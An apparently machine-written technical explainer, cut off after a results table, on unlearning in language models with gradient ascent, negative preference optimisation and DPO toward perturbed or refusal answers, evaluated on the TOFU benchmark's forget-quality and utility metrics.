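# Making language models forget with direct preference optimisation: training against the original answer and towards a perturbed one

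## What does it mean for a language model to forget, and how is it measured?

Machine unlearning is the removal of particular training data's influence from a trained model. For large language models, it usually involves a short extra round of training. This round can use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to raise the probability of one relative to the other. Developers normally use DPO to make a model's replies more helpful. To make a model forget, they build pairs in which the rejected answer is the one the model learnt and the preferred answer is a synthetic variant with its facts changed. Whether the result counts as forgetting depends on what is measured, and the standard measure is based on the probabilities that a model assigns to whole sentences.

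A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a question and the answer so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a complete answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Products of many small numbers are awkward to handle, so researchers add logarithms instead:

log P(answer | question) = log P(token 1 | question) + log P(token 2 | question, token 1) + …

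An answer of twelve tokens, each with probability 0.6, has a log-probability of 12 × ln 0.6, or about −6.1 nats (the nat is the unit for natural logarithms). Zero corresponds to a probability of 1, and there is no lower limit. Ordinary training raises the log-probability of the training text, which is the same as lowering the prediction loss (the negative log-probability).

People want models to forget things mostly for legal and practical reasons. Li, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Machine Unlearning in Large Language Models*, list personal data, copyrighted text and hazardous knowledge as candidates for removal, and cite the "right to be forgotten" in the European Union's data protection law. Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *TOFU*, imagine a private person who is mentioned in a single Wikipedia article and would rather not have a chatbot answer questions about them. Such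 a person is a more realistic target for unlearning than a head of state or Harry Potter, who appear throughout the training data.

The cleanest way to grant a request to remove text is to delete it from the training data and train the model again. The forget set is the training examples to remove, the retain set is the rest of the training data, and the retrained model is one trained on the retain set alone. An unlearned model succeeds to the extent that it behaves like the retrained model. A retrained model may well make up answers about the forgotten person, in which case the unlearned model should make up answers in much the same way and need not stay silent or admit ignorance.

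Retraining is too expensive to repeat for every request. In *Nullify*, Zhai, Liu and colleagues (2026) report about 300 minutes for retraining on a small benchmark, using one data-centre graphics processor, and 14.5 minutes for gradient ascent, a faster substitute. The 300 minutes cover only fine-tuning, the late stage in which an already trained model, here one with 7 billion parameters, is trained further on a few thousand short questions and answers. Rerunning the original training on a large part of the web would cost millions of dollars.

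### Gradient ascent and catastrophic collapse

Gradient ascent is the older method of forgetting, and the idea behind it is simple. If training lowered the prediction loss on the forget set, then raising that loss should undo the training. In practice the optimiser minimises

L = average of log P(original answer | question) over the forget set,

where the original answer is the forget-set answer that the model learnt.

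This loss has no lower bound. Cutting an answer's probability tenfold lowers the loss by 2.3 nats whether the probability falls from 0.5 to 0.05 or from one in a billion to one in ten billion, although the second cut makes no practical difference to what the model writes. The method also makes its largest updates on examples that no longer need unlearning. A model computes a token's probability p from a raw score, and the derivative of log p with respect to that score is 1 − p. This derivative is close to 0 when the model has memorised the answer and close to 1 once the answer has become improbable.

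Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, analysed forgetting in logistic regression, a far simpler model than a language model. They proved that under gradient ascent the parameters drift from their starting point in proportion to the number of steps, whereas under negative preference optimisation (NPO), a relative of DPO that they proposed, the drift grows only with the logarithm of that number.

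The weights that store the unwanted answers also store grammar and everything else the model can do, so unlimited drift ends in what Zhang and colleagues call catastrophic collapse, where the model becomes useless and produces gibberish. Maini and colleagues tested a variant of gradient ascent that also penalised drift on the retain set. After two passes through the forget set, their model answered a question about a writer's future plans with "a successful Marais Marauders series behind running running running". In Zhang and colleagues' smallest task, gradient ascent came closest to the retrained model at the sixth update and then deteriorated sharply. Stopping at the best point would help, but they found no pattern that predicts when it comes.

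Newer models have the same problem. Turani, Parraga and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection*, ran gradient ascent on Llama 3 models of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. With 40 questions to forget, utility stayed within about 0.01 of its starting value. With 200 questions, it fell to 0.00 on all three models and on two Gemma 4 models. Part of the difference comes from the number of updates. At 32 questions per update, ten passes over 40 questions make ten to twenty updates, while five passes over 200 make about thirty.

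The usual remedy is to add a weighted retain loss to the forgetting loss. The retain loss is the ordinary next-token loss on examples from the retain set. Maini and colleagues draw one retain example for each forget example, so the amount of computation still grows only with the size of the forget set. When Zhang and colleagues added a retain loss to NPO and raised its weight from 0 to 2, utility improved, and the model also moved closer to the retrained one on the forget set. They guess that the retain loss preserves the form of an answer while the forgetting loss removes the fact. At a weight of 5, forgetting got worse.

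Adding a retain loss does not guarantee that a model stays useful after gradient ascent, though. In the 200-question task of Turani and colleagues, gradient ascent with a retain loss left utility at 0.05 for the 1-billion-parameter model and 0.16 for the 3-billion one. The 8-billion model kept a utility of 0.62, almost its starting value, but its answers to the forget questions were still junk, with an average probability of 0.05 of being clean text according to an automatic classifier.

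### The TOFU benchmark

Comparing an unlearned model with a retrained one requires training the retrained one, which nobody can do for knowledge picked up from the open web. Maini and colleagues avoided this problem by inventing the knowledge. Their benchmark, the Task of Fictitious Unlearning (TOFU), consists of 4,000 question-answer pairs, 20 about each of 200 fictitious writers. GPT-4 wrote the pairs. A first attempt with a loose prompt produced writers born mostly between 1970 and 1980, with "echoes", "shadows" and "tides" in their book titles, so the researchers fixed each writer's birthplace, birth year, genre, parents' occupations and other attributes in advance.

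An experiment begins by fine-tuning a model on all 4,000 pairs, which raised the share of the reference answers' wording that Llama-2-7B reproduced from 36% to 98%. The task is then to remove 2, 10 or 20 of the writers, who account for 40, 200 or 400 questions (1%, 5% or 10% of the data). The retrained model is a second copy of the original model, fine-tuned on only the remaining pairs. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls TOFU the de facto testbed for unlearning in language models, and most of the experiments on forgetting with DPO use it.

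The central quantity is the truth ratio, which compares how probable a model finds wrong answers with how probable it finds the right one. One of the questions asks in what genre Carmen Montenegro predominantly writes. The original answer is that she "predominantly writes in the genre of Historical Fiction". The test does not use that sentence, because fine-tuning has inflated the probability of its exact wording. It uses a paraphrase by GPT-4: "Carmen Montenegro's primary literary genre is Historical Fiction." GPT-4 also wrote five perturbed answers for each question, with instructions to keep the template of the text and make it factually incorrect. One of them reads "Carmen Montenegro's primary literary genre is Romance." The formula is

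truth ratio = (mean of P(wrong answer)^(1/length) over the five wrong answers) ÷ P(right paraphrase)^(1/length),

with length in tokens. The exponent turns the probability of a whole answer into a typical probability per token, so that long answers do not lose merely by being long.

Suppose the paraphrase has twelve tokens and a log-probability of −6 nats. That is −0.5 nats per token, or a per-token probability of e^(−0.5) = 0.61. If the five wrong answers average 0.30 per token, the truth ratio is 0.30 ÷ 0.61 = 0.49, so the paraphrase is clearly more probable per token than the wrong answers. If the paraphrase then falls to −9.6 nats, a per-token probability of 0.45, and the wrong answers don't change, the ratio rises to 0.67. Zhai and colleagues report similar values for Llama-2-7B on the 5% task, with a forget-set truth ratio of 0.49 before unlearning and 0.66 for the retrained model.

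A model with no information about a writer need not have a ratio of 1, because some true answers are also the natural guess. For example, it will still assign higher probabilities to some genres than to others. The benchmark therefore compares each model with the retrained one instead of setting a fixed target.

### Forget quality and model utility

The unlearned and retrained models each produce one truth ratio per question in the forget set. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test compares the share of each model's ratios that lie at or below a value x. If 70% of the unlearned model's ratios are at or below 0.6 and only 40% of the retrained model's are, the gap at that point is 0.30. The test finds the largest gap, D, over all values of x and converts it into a p-value, which is the probability of a gap at least that large if both sets of ratios came from the same distribution. Forget quality is this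 p-value, and by convention anything above 0.05 counts as success.

Comparing whole distributions reveals failures that a summary figure would miss. Zhai and colleagues report a gradient-ascent model whose forget-set truth ratio was 0.66, the same as the retrained model's. But the individual ratios were spread differently, so its forget quality was below 0.01. Its utility was 0.00.

Model utility measures how well the model keeps the knowledge it should not forget. It combines three scores on each of three sets of questions: the retain set, real authors, and general facts about the world. The scores are the probability of the correct answer, the overlap in wording between the generated and the correct answer, and the truth ratio, reversed so that higher is better. Utility is the harmonic mean of the nine numbers, so one low score reduces it sharply. Eight scores of 0.6 and one of 0.05 have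 an ordinary average of 0.54 but a harmonic mean of 0.27. In practice, utility peaks well below 1. Both the untouched and the retrained Llama-2-7B score about 0.62, because several of the nine numbers are near 0.5 even for a healthy model. None of the nine comes from the forget set, so Turani and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter model could keep a utility of 0.62 while writing nonsense about the people it was supposed to forget.

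### What the p-value can and cannot show

A low forget quality means that the unlearned and retrained models differ by more than chance would explain, but a high one means only that the test found no difference, which does not show that there is none.

The p-value also doesn't measure how large the difference is. *Temper-Then-Tilt* (2026) gives an approximation for when both models answer the same n questions, in which the p-value is roughly 2 × exp(−n × D²). The number of questions therefore matters as much as the gap D. With a gap of 0.2, the p-value is 0.40 for 40 questions, which passes easily, and 0.0007 for 200 questions, which clearly fails. The table applies this to the three TOFU tasks, using the p-values that Maini and colleagues give for a Llama-2-7B that has forgotten nothing. The 10% task has 300 questions here because the evaluation samples at most that many.

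| Share to forget | Questions tested | Largest gap that passes | p-value with nothing forgotten | Gap implied by that p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 40 | 0.30 | 5.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.45 |
| 5% | 200 | 0.14 | 4.7 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.41 |
| 10% | 300 | 0.11 | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 0.38 |

The untouched model's p-value is more than fifteen orders of magnitude lower on the 10% task than on the 1% task, even though the gap being tested is slightly smaller. A p-value of 10⁻¹⁹ therefore doesn't indicate much more memorisation than one of 10⁻⁴, and forget quality isn't comparable across tasks. The 1% task is also easy to pass by luck, since its 40 questions concern only two invented people.

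Forgetting too much also lowers the score. Maini and colleagues tested a model with random weights on the 1% task, and it scored 5.0 × 10⁻⁴, the same as the model that had forgotten nothing. In the 5% task of Turani and colleagues, gradient ascent scored 1.9 × 10⁻¹¹⁹ on the two smaller Llama models. That is the lowest value the test can give with 200 questions, and it means that the truth ratios of the collapsed model and the retrained one did not overlap at all. A very low p-value can therefore mean either that the model still remembers or that it has been wrecked.

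Before any TOFU training, Llama-2-7B has no knowledge of the 200 writers to forget. Yet when compared with the retrained models, it passed only the 1% task, with a score of 0.17, and failed the 5% task with 0.03 and the 10% task with 0.003. This is presumably because the retrained models learned the style of TOFU answers from the retain set and the base model did not. Forget quality therefore measures how closely a model resembles one particular retrained model, so a model can fail even if it lacks the knowledge.

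The opposite error, where a broken model passes the test, also happens. Maini and colleagues warn that a model which outputs gibberish may give right and wrong answers similar, very low probabilities and so match the retrained model's truth ratios by accident, which is why they always read forget quality alongside model utility. This helps less when the model outputs gibberish only on the forget questions, because forget quality is calculated from the probabilities of sentences fixed in advance, not from what the model writes. *Alternate Preference Optimization for Unlearning Factual Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Mekala, Dorna and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4o mini to judge the written answers. A gradient-ascent model passed the 1% task with a forget quality of 0.24, but its answers about the forgotten writers scored 0.56 for making sense, against 0.97 for the retrained model's. *Reference-Specific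 Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth* (2025) argues that the choice of reference sentences also matters.

The numerator of the truth ratio matters most for forgetting with DPO. It consists of perturbed answers, which follow the template of the true answer but change the fact, and the preferred answers in the training pairs are much the same kind of sentence. Gradient ascent directly lowers only the probability of the right answer, whereas training towards perturbed answers also raises the probability of the kind of sentence counted as wrong in the test. This makes it easier to match the retrained model's truth ratios, so a given forget quality is weaker evidence that the knowledge has gone. Training can also overshoot by making the false answers more probable than they would be under a model without the knowledge, in which case the truth ratios rise above the retrained model's and forget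 quality drops again.

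## How does a preference loss become a forgetting loss?

DPO was developed as a simpler way to train chatbots on human judgements. In the older procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and developers train a reward model to score answers in a way that predicts those choices. A reinforcement-learning algorithm then adjusts the language model so that its answers score highly. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) replaced the reward model and the reinforcement learning with a single loss computed on the pairs. Its derivation explains where the reference model and the number β come from, and the forgetting loss keeps both.

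### From rewards to log-ratios

Reinforcement learning from human feedback maximises

average reward − β × KL(current model, reference model).

The reference model is a frozen copy of the model before this round of training. An answer's log-ratio is its log-probability under the current model minus its log-probability under the reference model. The KL divergence is the average log-ratio over answers that the current model generates. It is zero when the two models are identical and grows as they diverge. The KL penalty keeps the model's answers close to the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate and stops the model from giving the same few high-scoring answers every time. A larger β strengthens the penalty.

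This objective has an exact solution. For each question, the best possible model is

P*(answer) = P_ref(answer) × exp(reward ÷ β) ÷ Z,

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities of all answers add up to 1. To see why, rewrite the objective in terms of P*. It becomes a constant minus β times the KL divergence between the current model and P*, which is smallest when the two are the same. The best model is therefore a reweighted reference model. If one answer's reward is 1 higher than another's, its odds against that answer rise by a factor of 2.7 at β = 1 and by a factor of about 22,000 at β = 0.1.

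The formula is hard to use directly, because Z is a sum over every possible answer. Rafailov and colleagues solved it for the reward instead:

reward = β × log-ratio + β × log Z.

Any language model, taken together with a reference model, thus implies a reward for every answer, up to a constant that depends only on the question. That constant disappears when two answers to the same question are compared. The standard model of human choices, named after the statisticians Bradley and Terry, needs nothing more than such a comparison. It gives the probability that a judge prefers answer A to answer B as σ(reward of A − reward of B), where σ(t) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−t)) turns any number into a probability. Substituting the implied rewards gives

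P(judge prefers A to B) = σ(β × margin),

margin = log-ratio of A − log-ratio of B.

The DPO loss is the negative logarithm of this probability, −log σ(β × margin), averaged over all pairs, where A is the answer the judge preferred. Minimising it fits the implied reward to the judges' choices. The language model itself implies the reward, so no second training stage is needed.

### The original answer as the rejected one

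In forgetting, no judge compares anything. Each question in the forget set gets a pair in which the original answer is the rejected one and some substitute is the preferred one. Li and colleagues credit Maini and colleagues with pioneering this use of DPO, with refusals such as "I do not know the answer" as substitutes. But Maini and colleagues took only inspiration from DPO for the method they report. They also tried the DPO loss itself, found it "unstable and difficult to optimize", and settled on ordinary next-token training on the refusals. Mekala and colleagues used perturbed answers as substitutes. They call their method alternate preference optimisation (AltPO), and its loss for one pair is

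L = −(2/β) × log σ(β × margin),

margin = log-ratio of the perturbed answer − log-ratio of the original answer.

They average this over several perturbed answers to each question and add a weighted retain loss.

The effect on the model comes from the gradient. The derivative of log σ(t) is σ(−t), and the β that comes out of the brackets cancels the β in 2/β, which leaves

gradient of L = −w × [gradient of log P(perturbed) − gradient of log P(original)],

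w = 2σ(−β × margin).

Before the first update, the current and reference models are identical, so the margin is 0, σ(0) is one half and the gradient weight w is 1. The first update is therefore a plain gradient step that raises the log-probability of the perturbed answer and lowers that of the original answer with equal weight. As the margin grows, w shrinks towards 0.

The loss of Rafailov and colleagues doesn't include the factor 2/β, which makes the loss 20 times larger at β = 0.1. The factor hardly changes the size of the updates, because AdamW, the optimiser in most of these experiments, rescales gradients, but it does change the balance with the retain loss. At the same β, a retain-loss weight of 1 with the factor is equivalent to a weight of 0.05 without it, so weights from papers that use different conventions aren't directly comparable.

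In each training step, the program computes the log-probabilities of both answers under the current model and subtracts those under the reference model, which can be stored in advance because they never change. This gives a log-ratio for each answer, and the difference between the two is the margin, which determines w. The program then updates the parameters to make the perturbed answer more probable and the original answer less probable, with both changes scaled by w. In the same update, the retain loss pushes the model towards the correct answer to some other question.

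### A worked example

Suppose the original answer starts at a log-probability of −5 and the perturbed answer at −45, with β = 0.1. The original answer is far more probable, but neither log-probability has changed yet, so both log-ratios and the margin are 0. The loss is 20 × ln 2 = 13.9, and the gradient weight is 1.

After some training, the original answer has a log-probability of −15 and the perturbed answer −35. Their log-ratios are −10 and +10, so the margin is 20 and β × margin is 2. The loss has fallen to 20 × ln(1 + e^(−2)) = 2.5, and the weight to 2 × 0.119 = 0.24. The pair now affects the parameter update about a quarter as much as it did at the start.

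At this point the original answer is still 20 nats above the perturbed one, which makes it about 500 million times more probable. The margin measures how far the two answers have moved since training began, so a pair can have a low loss long before the perturbed answer becomes the more probable one. For the two to be equally probable, at −25 each, the margin would have to reach 40, where the weight is only 0.04. The model need not give either answer. At −15, the exact wording of the original answer has a probability of about 3 in 10 million, and most of the probability has gone to sentences outside the pair.

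The loss also doesn't depend on which answer's probability changed. The margin can reach 20 because the original answer's log-probability fell from −5 to −25 while the perturbed answer's stayed the same. It can also reach 20 because the perturbed answer's log-probability rose from −45 to −25 while the original answer's stayed at −5. The loss is equally low in both cases, but in the second the original answer is as probable as it was before training.

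Mekala and colleagues removed the rejected answer from the loss to test the effect of the preferred answer alone. On TOFU's 10% task, Llama-2-7B then reached a forget quality of only 2.5 × 10⁻¹², compared with 0.74 when the loss included both answers. Raising the probability of false answers did not, by itself, lower the probability of the correct answer enough.

### Where training stops

In ordinary preference training, judges can disagree, which gives the loss a finite optimum. If 70% of judges prefer answer A to answer B, the average loss is lowest where σ(β × margin) = 0.7, which at β = 0.1 is a margin of 8.5 nats. In a forgetting pair, the perturbed answer is always preferred. Increasing the margin therefore always lowers the loss, and the KL penalty in the derivation no longer sets a stopping point. Its only remaining effect is to slow training through the shrinking gradient weight.

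The KL penalty, the derivation's other safeguard, weakens too. It applies to everything the model might generate in answer to the training questions, whereas the DPO loss measures log-ratios only for the two answers in each pair. Rafailov and colleagues expected both answers to be typical of the reference model, and when the answers weren't, the researchers first trained that model on the preferred ones. The model would practically never give a perturbed answer at −45. The forgetting loss also contains no questions from outside the forget set, so AltPO needs a retain loss.

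The gradient weight therefore helps considerably to keep the model intact. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version of their method without the weight could cause a language model to degenerate. Mekala and colleagues tested the same change for forgetting. They kept the perturbed answers and the retain loss but replaced the DPO loss with the plain difference between the two log-probabilities, which amounts to fixing w at 1. Forget quality on the 10% task fell from 0.74 to 0.14, which still passes. The score for sensible answers about the forgotten writers fell from 0.88 to 0.49, while model utility barely changed (0.62 and 0.61).

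### Negative preference optimisation

A forget set supplies answers to avoid and no better ones to put in their place. Zhang and colleagues therefore deleted the preferred answer from the DPO loss altogether. What is left is negative preference optimisation (NPO):

L = −(2/β) × log σ(−β × log-ratio of the original answer)
= (2/β) × log(1 + (P ÷ P_ref)^β),

where P and P_ref are the original answer's probabilities under the current and the reference model. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives*, call this step heuristic, and they have a point. The Bradley-Terry model describes a choice between two answers, and here there is only one. The deletion amounts to comparing the original answer with an imaginary one whose log-ratio always stays at 0.

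The second form of the loss shows why NPO has a lower bound. The ratio P ÷ P_ref is positive, so the logarithm is of a number above 1, and the loss can approach 0 but never reach it. Without the 1 inside the logarithm, the loss would be twice the log-ratio, which is the gradient ascent loss apart from constants and has no lower bound.

Its gradient is

gradient of L = w × gradient of log P(original),

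w = 2σ(β × log-ratio) = 2P^β ÷ (P^β + P_ref^β).

NPO is thus gradient ascent with updates that shrink for each example as the model forgets it. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) uses this to write the loss more simply, as log P(original) multiplied by w, where w is recalculated at every step and treated as a constant when differentiating. As β approaches 0, w approaches 1 and NPO becomes gradient ascent.

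In the worked example, β = 0.1 and the original answer's log-ratio after training is −10, so the NPO weight is 2σ(−1) = 0.54 and the loss is 6.3. The table compares the losses at four points, all with the same β.

| Original answer | Perturbed answer | Gradient ascent weight | NPO loss | NPO weight | DPO loss | DPO weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | −45 | 1 | 13.9 | 1 | 13.9 | 1 |
| −15 | −35 | 1 | 6.3 | 0.54 | 2.5 | 0.24 |
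| −25 | −25 | 1 | 2.5 | 0.24 | 0.4 | 0.04 |
| −5 | −25 | 1 | 13.9 | 1 | 2.5 | 0.24 |

DPO's updates weaken sooner than NPO's because raising the probability of the perturbed answer also increases the margin. In the bottom row, where the model has learnt the perturbed answer and forgotten nothing, NPO would still push the original answer down at full strength, and DPO at a quarter of that. The perturbed answer gives the model something to write instead, but learning it weakens the push to forget the original.

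NPO gives every token in an answer the same weight. Wang and colleagues studied giving each token its own weight. Multiplying each token's loss by a power of its probability counteracts gradient ascent's tendency to make its largest updates where that probability is already low.

They measured the effect by taking the dot product of the gradient of the forgetting loss and the gradient of the model's performance on a given set of data. A negative product means that the next step will make the model worse on those data. When they used gradient ascent on Llama-2-7B for TOFU's 5% task, the product for the forget set fell to about −350,000 within about 60 steps, and the product for other data fell about as far. With the token weights, the harm to other data was considerably smaller than the effect on the forget set. They attribute the improvement to the weights acting like early stopping, which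 also fairly describes the brake in NPO and DPO. However, none of the existing losses they examined left the model's other knowledge fully intact.

### How fast the model drifts

The theorem by Zhang and colleagues that NPO drifts logarithmically and gradient ascent linearly rests on specific assumptions. Their logistic regression predicts a yes-or-no label from d input numbers with one parameter for each. It has to forget n examples, with n no larger than d, and training uses the forgetting loss alone. The examples must be nearly orthogonal, meaning that the inner product of any two inputs is at most a small constant divided by n, so that forgetting one example has little effect on the others. Drift here is the overall change in the model's raw scores on the forget examples. After t steps of size η,

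gradient ascent: drift is proportional to η × t ÷ √n,

NPO: drift is proportional to √n × log(C × η × t ÷ n + 1),

up to constants that depend on the size of the inputs and the starting parameters and, for NPO, on β.

The proof compares how fast an example's score moves once the example is unlearned. Gradient ascent keeps moving the score by about the same amount at every step. Under NPO, the gradient weight falls roughly as e^(−β × distance), where the distance is how far the score has already moved, so each further unit of movement takes longer than the one before.

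Suppose that a step with weight 1 lowers an answer's log-probability by one nat. Gradient ascent then lowers it by 100 nats in 100 steps and by 1,000 nats in 1,000 steps. NPO with β = 0.1 lowers it by about 29 nats in 100 steps and 53 in 1,000, and ten times as many steps again would add only another 23. The drift never stops, though, because a lower bound on the loss doesn't limit how far the parameters can move.

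The theorem's main assumption, that examples have nearly orthogonal internal representations, probably fails for language models, since twenty questions about the same writer share a name and much of their wording. *IMU* (2025) later analyses gradient ascent as weighting all examples equally and NPO as weighting each one individually, but states that its bounds don't establish which is strictly faster. The theorem also doesn't cover DPO with a preferred answer, although the brake has the same mathematical form there.

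Zhang and colleagues compared DPO with NPO and gradient ascent in a small simulation with 200 examples to forget, 1,000 to retain and 128 trainable parameters. There were only two possible labels, so they chose DPO's preferred label by coin flip. Gradient ascent came close to the retrained model on the forget examples within 1,200 steps, but kept drifting away from it on the retain examples, even with a retain loss. In one version of the task, this happened even though its learning rate was a tenth of NPO's. With a retain loss, both NPO and DPO drifted slowly on the retain examples and then levelled off. NPO offered the best trade-off between forgetting and retaining.

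Slow drift lengthens training. *UPCORE* (2025), which edited a single layer of a language model, reports that NPO trained very slowly and needed many more passes over the data before the model's answers stopped overlapping with the ones it was meant to forget. Li and colleagues describe a similar trade-off in their survey, rating preference methods high for preserving utility and medium for robust forgetting, and gradient ascent low for utility and high for forgetting.

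### The 2024 experiments on TOFU

Zhang and colleagues then tested NPO on TOFU with the chat version of Llama-2-7B, making ten passes over the forget set and averaging over five random seeds. On the 1% task, some older methods also passed the forget-quality test, but NPO scored higher. On the 5% task, only versions of NPO passed, and on the 10% task, only NPO with a retain loss both passed and kept most of the model's utility.

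These comparisons use each method's results from the pass with its highest forget quality. A developer without a retrained model couldn't identify that pass. Choosing it probably overstates gradient ascent's performance more than NPO's, because NPO's forget quality levelled off after several passes, while gradient ascent's peaked and then collapsed.

They also tested NPO on forgetting much more of the data than the benchmark's three tasks require. With the retain loss at its ordinary weight, NPO passed at 20% and 30% but failed at 50%, with a forget quality of around 10⁻³. Raising the weight to 5 brought forget quality at 50% above 0.05, although that weight had been too high for the 10% task. For 90%, they used a weight of 12. Utility was above 0.55 at both 50% and 90%, compared with about 0.62 for an untouched model.

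The 90% result is based on a test of only 20 of the 180 writers the model was supposed to forget. TOFU provides the paraphrased and perturbed answers needed for the truth ratio only for its standard forget sets, so Zhang and colleagues calculated forget quality from the 10% forget set throughout.

DPO did poorly in these experiments, but Zhang and colleagues tried it on TOFU only with "I don't know" and similar sentences as the preferred answers, and only with β = 0.1. The resulting models also tended to say they didn't know common facts. Mekala and colleagues later repeated the comparison, tuning the learning rate, β and retain-loss weight for every method and averaging over three seeds. DPO with refusals then passed the 5% and 10% tasks, with forget qualities of 0.18 and 0.37, so at least part of its earlier failure was due to the settings.

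NPO's forget quality held up in the same comparison, at 0.46, 0.24 and 0.68 on the 1%, 5% and 10% tasks, but the quality of its written answers did not. Zhang and colleagues had described the answers of NPO with a retain loss as fluent sentences with the wrong facts. But when Mekala and colleagues had GPT-4o mini judge whether answers about the forgotten writers made sense, NPO scored 0.65, 0.35 and 0.20 on the three tasks, while the retrained models scored at least 0.97. (A second table in their paper gives 0.52 for the 10% task, still far below the retrained model.) When asked about the profession of one writer's father, an NPO model began its reply with "bHs she San's his el friend".

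This may be because NPO lowers the probability of one sentence for each question. Probabilities must add up to 1, so the lost probability has to go to other sentences. The NPO loss doesn't favour sensible sentences over senseless ones, and the retain loss contains only questions about other people.

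## Why prefer a false answer to a refusal, or to no answer at all?

NPO models often write nonsense about the people they have forgotten, which suggests giving the model a substitute for the original answer. The substitute can be a perturbed answer, as in AltPO, or a refusal such as "I don't know", as in IdkPO. Both methods use the same loss, questions and rejected answers. *On the Hidden Costs of Counterfactual Knowledge Training in LLM Unlearning* (2026) uses a different name, DPO-Rej, for the version with refusals, and DPO-CF for one that trains the model to prefer whole passages of false text about a person.

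NPO's main advantage is that it needs no substitute answer. A developer can apply it to a news article or a chapter of a novel as easily as to a question and answer, and training processes one answer per forget example instead of two. Perturbed answers are harder to supply. Mekala and colleagues designed AltPO for facts in question-and-answer form and write that it would need further adaptation for other kinds of text. In *Distribution Preference Optimization*, Qin, Wu and colleagues (2025) left AltPO out of their experiments on news articles because they considered it too closely tailored to TOFU.

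### The case for a refusal

A refusal contains no made-up claims about anyone, and the same short list of refusals can be used for every question. Many developers would also want a chatbot to refuse questions about a person who has asked to be removed.

Refusal training uses the same few sentences as the preferred answer to hundreds of different questions. Questions about writers to forget look like questions about writers to keep, so a model can lower its forgetting loss by refusing everything, and only the retain loss discourages this. In *Attention Smoothing Is All You Need For Unlearning* (2026), a model trained on refusals with a retain loss for TOFU's 10% task scored only 14% for overlap with the correct answers about writers it was supposed to remember. Zhang and colleagues point out that a model that always says "I don't know" has forgotten well in a certain sense but is of little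 use.

The model in *Attention Smoothing* had hardly lost the forgotten answers either. It almost never wrote them (an overlap of 1%), yet their average probability was still 74%. These two results are compatible because TOFU's probability score is a typical probability per token, calculated with the earlier part of the answer already filled in. Take an answer of twelve tokens, each with probability 0.99. If training cuts the first token to 0.01 and changes nothing else, the model will almost always begin with a refusal, but the per-token probability of the original answer only falls to

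(0.01 × 0.99¹¹)^(1/12) = 0.68.

Anyone who supplies the first word of the original answer can then get the rest. *Cascade* (Yu, Duan and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern in a Llama-3.2-3B model trained to refuse only the forget questions. The model's utility stayed at 0.62, so refusals don't have to spread to other questions. But the original answers kept a probability of 0.79, and on average the model could complete an answer given about the first 29% of it, so its "I don't know" was false, even if harmless.

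Both of these models learnt the refusals by ordinary next-token training. IdkPO also lowers the probability of the original answer directly, which makes a large difference. Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) compared IdkPO with next-token training on refusals on Llama-3.2-1B, using *OpenUnlearning*, their software framework for comparing unlearning methods. They combined four measures of forgetting into a score between 0 and 1, where higher means less knowledge remains. Next-token training on refusals scored 0.08, and IdkPO scored 0.56.

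### The case for a perturbed answer

A model retrained without any data about a writer will usually name a plausible profession when asked what the writer's father did for a living. A perturbed answer is the same kind of guess, so training towards it should bring the original model closer to the retrained one than training towards a refusal would.

Mekala and colleagues also favour perturbed answers for stability. A refusal differs greatly from anything the model would otherwise have answered, so they expect learning it to require larger changes to the weights, which can damage the quality of the model's text. A perturbed answer has the length, tone and sentence structure the model already uses, particularly if the model wrote it. *CiPO* (2026), which applies the idea to reasoning models, makes the same argument for answers the model generates.

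Their other argument concerns privacy. A model that writes nonsense about twenty people and good prose about everyone else reveals whose information its developers removed. A refusal can reveal this too, if the model normally guesses when it lacks the information. An invented profession is much less conspicuous, but it is also a false claim that a reader may believe. Mekala and colleagues leave open whether an unlearned model should guess or refuse. They suggest that developers remove the knowledge first and then adapt the model to whichever behaviour they want.

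### The AltPO comparison

Mekala and colleagues tested these arguments on TOFU with Llama-2-7B. They trained every method for the equivalent of ten passes over the forget set. For AltPO, they used two passes with five perturbed answers per question, which gives about the same number of updates. For each method, they searched over three learning rates, three retain-loss weights and, where the loss has a β, four values of β, then chose the settings with the best trade-off between forget quality and model utility.

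Neither of those measures covers what the model writes about the forgotten people, so they added two more. One is forget utility, the average score that GPT-4o mini gives the model's answers to the questions in the forget set. An answer scores 1 if it is coherent and consistent with the question, and 0 otherwise. A clear refusal scores 1, while an answer that changes the person's name scores 0.

Cleanness indistinguishability applies the forget quality test, with the same pass mark, to the written answers. A small classifier estimates the probability that each answer is clean text rather than gibberish, and the test compares these probabilities with those for the retrained model's answers.

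| Model and task | Method | Forget quality | Cleanness indistinguishability | Model utility | Forget utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, 10% | NPO | 0.68 | 1.5 × 10⁻¹³ | 0.64 | 0.20 |
| | IdkPO | 0.37 | 1.5 × 10⁻²⁶ | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| | AltPO | 0.74 | 0.92 | 0.62 | 0.86 |
| Llama-2-7B, 5% | NPO | 0.24 | 1.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.63 | 0.35 |
| | IdkPO | 0.18 | 6.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| | AltPO | 0.26 | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.83 |
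| Llama-2-7B, 1% | NPO | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.65 |
| | IdkPO | 0.60 | 6.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.52 | 1.00 |
| | AltPO | 0.94 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.83 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, 10% | NPO | 0.12 | 3.0 × 10⁻⁴⁹ | 0.58 | 0.26 |
| | IdkPO | 0.009 | 2.5 × 10⁻⁵⁶ | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| | AltPO | 0.51 | 2.8 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.56 | 0.86 |

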